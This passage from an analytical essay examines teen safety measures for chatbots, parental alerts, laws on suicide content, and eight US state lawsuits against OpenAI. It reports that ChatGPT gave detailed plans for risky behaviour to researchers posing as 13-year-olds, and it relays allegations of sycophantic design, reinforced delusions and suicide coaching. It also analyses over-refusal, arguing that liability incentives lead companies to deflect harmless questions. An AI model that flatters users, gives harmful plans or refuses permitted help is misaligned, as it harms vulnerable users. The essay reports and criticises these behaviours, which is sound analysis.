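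For most people this is a small nuisance. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* (2026) found that some adults objected less to the extra step than to being misread and having to hand over more personal information to correct the mistake. The burden is probably greater for someone who chose a chatbot because they were afraid to tell a person about their suicidal thoughts. They may not want to show their face or passport to get a fuller answer. They can carry on in teen mode, but age predictions change over time, so an adult who has confided in ChatGPT for months could find it more guarded without knowing why.

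The system can also mistake a teenager for an adult. Linked parents get a notice before the teen protections end, but according to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, only the teenager can complete the verification needed to correct the error. A teenager who prefers the adult version has little reason to do that.

### When parents and the police hear about it

OpenAI can notify parents when it detects signs of serious danger, but only if the parent and teenager have linked their accounts. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* notes that other teenagers get the same version of the chatbot without the notifications, so those with the least involved parents are the least likely to have this protection.

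In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), OpenAI said it would contact parents if a teenager was in "acute distress" and might involve law enforcement in a rare emergency if it couldn't reach them. Altman limited police involvement to cases of imminent harm. This policy was much more intrusive than the one for adults, because OpenAI had said a few weeks earlier that it didn't refer self-harm cases to the police. The August 2026 announcement says that parents can be notified in "limited high-risk situations", now including some related to eating disorders, and that OpenAI limits what it shares. It doesn't mention the police, though OpenAI may not have abandoned that option.

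Meta's parental feature gives parents less detail about individual conversations. It shows which chatbots their teenager has talked to in the past seven days, according to NDTV's *Meta To Block AI Chatbots From Talking About Suicide, Self Harm*.

*ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*, from eWeek, reports that OpenAI has admitted it will sometimes alert parents when there is no real danger, and has argued that this is better than staying silent. That is right for many families, where an alert could save a life and a false alarm leads to an awkward conversation. But the harm from an alert, even a correct one, depends heavily on the parent. An alert could put a teenager in more danger if their distress comes from violence at home. Sharing fewer details with parents would help a teenager who has told ChatGPT something private about their sexuality, but it would do little for one whose parent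 is violent.

It is disputed whether the alerts work. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) is based on more than 4,000 prompts, sent before and after the August launch. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, and no parent received an alert. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) puts the overall count at two alerts in 450 prompts. Common Sense Media rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18.

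Two alerts from 450 prompts doesn't mean the system catches 0.4% of dangerous cases, because several prompts can belong to one conversation and some may not have been serious enough to justify telling a parent. The result for the new accounts is harder to discount. OpenAI disputes the findings and, according to EconoTimes, suggested that the testers may have finished many of their conversations before the parental controls were fully active. If so, the alerts may work better on established accounts, but a worried parent who has just linked accounts doesn't yet have the protection they think they have, and the company should tell them so.

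### Do blanket limits protect teenagers?

OpenAI bases its restrictions on research into child development, and *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) cites differences in how teenagers perceive risk, control impulses, respond to their peers and regulate their emotions. These differences are good reasons for special care. An impulse to attempt suicide may pass within minutes, and withholding information about methods during that time could save a life. But that short duration is also a reason to keep talking to the person until the impulse passes, so it supports withholding methods much more strongly than ending the discussion.

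There is also plenty of evidence that chatbots have handled teenagers badly. Ortutay (2026), in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot*, describes a 2025 test in which researchers posed as vulnerable 13-year-olds. ChatGPT typically warned them against risky behaviour but then gave them detailed, personalised plans for it. Common Sense Media urged companies to fix the limitations of their mental health support or disable it for teenagers, partly because safeguards weaken in long conversations.

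A ban has an advantage for a company that can't reliably judge intent, because a classifier can usually detect that a message is about self-harm more easily than it can determine why the person wrote it. But a ban still depends on software to recognise the subject and the user's age. It may fail in a long conversation for the same reasons as the safeguards it replaces, and it does nothing for a teenager who never names the subject.

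A ban on discussing suicide also covers the part of mental health where chatbots have improved most. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI and found that their responses to explicit suicide and self-harm content had improved significantly. The chatbots still missed warning signs of other conditions, such as eating disorders, mania and psychosis. About 20% of young people have a diagnosed mental health condition. The ban would not fix most of these failures, and it would remove some of the better answers.

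The main argument against bans is that some teenagers have nobody else to tell. More than 70% of US teenagers have turned to chatbots for companionship and half use AI companions regularly, according to Common Sense Media's 2025 survey. That doesn't show how many have nobody else to confide in, because a teenager can have both a chatbot and a best friend. RAND's survey provides slightly better evidence, since most of the young people who sought emotional help from a chatbot hadn't told anyone they did so, but people who have others to talk to also keep quiet about using a chatbot. Teenagers with nobody else to tell are probably a much smaller group than those who use chatbots for companionship, but a refusal would hurt them most.

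Some people may find it easier to tell a machine about personal problems. Peart and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who believed a computer was interviewing them were less afraid to disclose things about themselves, and showed sadness more intensely, than those who believed a person was. A teenager who is ashamed of self-harming might mention it to a chatbot first for that reason. If the chatbot replies only with a list of resources, the company has lost perhaps the best chance to persuade them to tell an adult.

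The Joint Commission, which accredits US healthcare organisations, requires mental health services to screen patients for suicidal thoughts from the age of 12. This weakens the idea that teenagers are too young to talk about suicide. It doesn't prove that a chatbot should conduct the same screening, because a clinic can follow up in ways a chatbot can't.

Teenagers may be able to get support from AI without the worst risks. Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists tested five AI therapy apps in more than 3,100 exchanges. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) rated one of the most popular apps an unacceptable risk but identified a safer design. The safer design helps the case against blanket bans, although a specialised app that handles these conversations well doesn't show that a general chatbot can.

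### What the laws require

Laws on chatbots and online safety mostly don't require the bans that companies have adopted. The table covers the laws' provisions on suicide and self-harm.

| Law | Trigger | What it depends on | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | A user expresses "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm" | What the user expresses, at any age | Refer the user to a crisis service, under a protocol that also covers what the chatbot produces |
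| New York's companion law | "suicidal ideation or expressions of self-harm" | What the user expresses, at any age | Make reasonable efforts to detect and address it, and refer the user to a crisis service |
| UK Online Safety Act | Content that "encourages, promotes or provides instructions for suicide", with similar wording for self-injury and eating disorders | What the content does, and whether a child could see it | Keep children from encountering it |
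| Australia's online safety codes | Restricted material, including self-harm material | The type of material and the user's age | Limit children's access to it |

New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require companion chatbots to give a referral when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, even without a plan. A student's request for suicide statistics or a parent's question about warning signs wouldn't trigger a referral under either law. Neither referral duty requires the chatbot to stop talking, so a company could comply by adding a helpline number to a full answer.

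California's law is less clear about what the chatbot itself may say. The protocol must prevent the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content. It makes more sense to read "content" as harmful content, since the law also calls for a reply that refers a suicidal person to help, but a cautious lawyer could read it as anything on the subject. The law adds some duties for users the company knows are minors, such as reminders to take a break, but the suicide protocol protects adults too.

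Peart and colleagues criticise both US laws for covering only expressed suicidal thoughts or self-harm and leaving out distress that emerges indirectly or gradually. The criticism is fair, but closing this gap by law would be difficult because a duty to act on signs such as poor sleep and low appetite could require companies to monitor nearly everyone.

Of the four, the British test comes closest to judging content by what it does. It doesn't cover someone's account of recovering from self-harm merely because of the subject. But a platform still has to distinguish recovery stories from encouragement across a large volume of posts, and it may spend less by putting the whole subject behind an age check. General-purpose chatbots have so far mostly been outside the Act's definitions, so the Act can't explain the teen rules at OpenAI and Meta.

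Australia's codes apply more directly because they cover AI companion chatbots as well as social media and other services. The chatbot provisions took effect in March 2026. Since they limit only what children can get, they give companies a reason to estimate users' ages, even if those companies would rather treat everyone the same.

### The eight state lawsuits

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to win users' trust by being agreeable, and that it then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, also accused it of coaching people to commit suicide. All but Arizona's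 attorney general are Republicans.

The suits rely on consumer protection law. The states say OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety and failed to disclose known risks, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They want penalties, damages and court orders requiring the company to change ChatGPT. OpenAI replied that its age-specific protections are "industry-leading" and that it wants to work with states on industry-wide policies.

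Companies have reason to take such suits seriously. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, notes that they follow Meta's $18 billion settlement of claims over children's safety. The law on chatbots is also unsettled. According to Peart and colleagues, a judge in a case against Character.AI declined to rule that a chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. By October 2025 no court had decided whether Section 230, which shields platforms from liability for what their users post, also covers AI-written text.

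This kind of liability probably gives companies more reason to refuse than to help. A harmful answer leaves a transcript that a lawyer can show to a jury, but if a teenager gets a refusal, closes the app and tells nobody, there may be no evidence that the refusal mattered. The allegations the states have publicised concern what ChatGPT said, not help it withheld. School filters have a similar imbalance, because a district can lose its subsidy for blocking too little but not for blocking too much.

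The threshold rule shows how large the effect could be. With the invented values used earlier (a benefit of 100 and a loss of 25), deflecting a question is worthwhile when the risk is above 20%. If the company gets the full benefit by avoiding a lawsuit but bears only 1 of the 25 because the user bears the rest, its own threshold falls to about 1%. It would then deflect a great many harmless questions even if it judged the risk correctly.

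Companies also have reasons not to refuse too often. A chatbot that does so loses users, and the states' central accusation is that OpenAI tried too hard to keep users. A bare refusal to a suicidal teenager could also expose a company to a lawsuit, since Adam Raine's parents complain in theirs that no safety protocol directed him to human help.

Consumer protection claims depend on what a company has promised. OpenAI advertises parental alerts, and if they fail as often as Common Sense Media's testers found, the advertising could become evidence against the company. OpenAI could respond by improving the alerts or by promising less. Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) reports that the states are seeking court-ordered safeguards. Their effect will depend heavily on how a court words them. An order to stop ChatGPT from discussing suicide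 with minors would be easy to check. It would be harder to enforce an order to withhold methods, keep the conversation open and help the teenager reach an adult, but that order would penalise a company for abandoning a teenager as well as for harming one.
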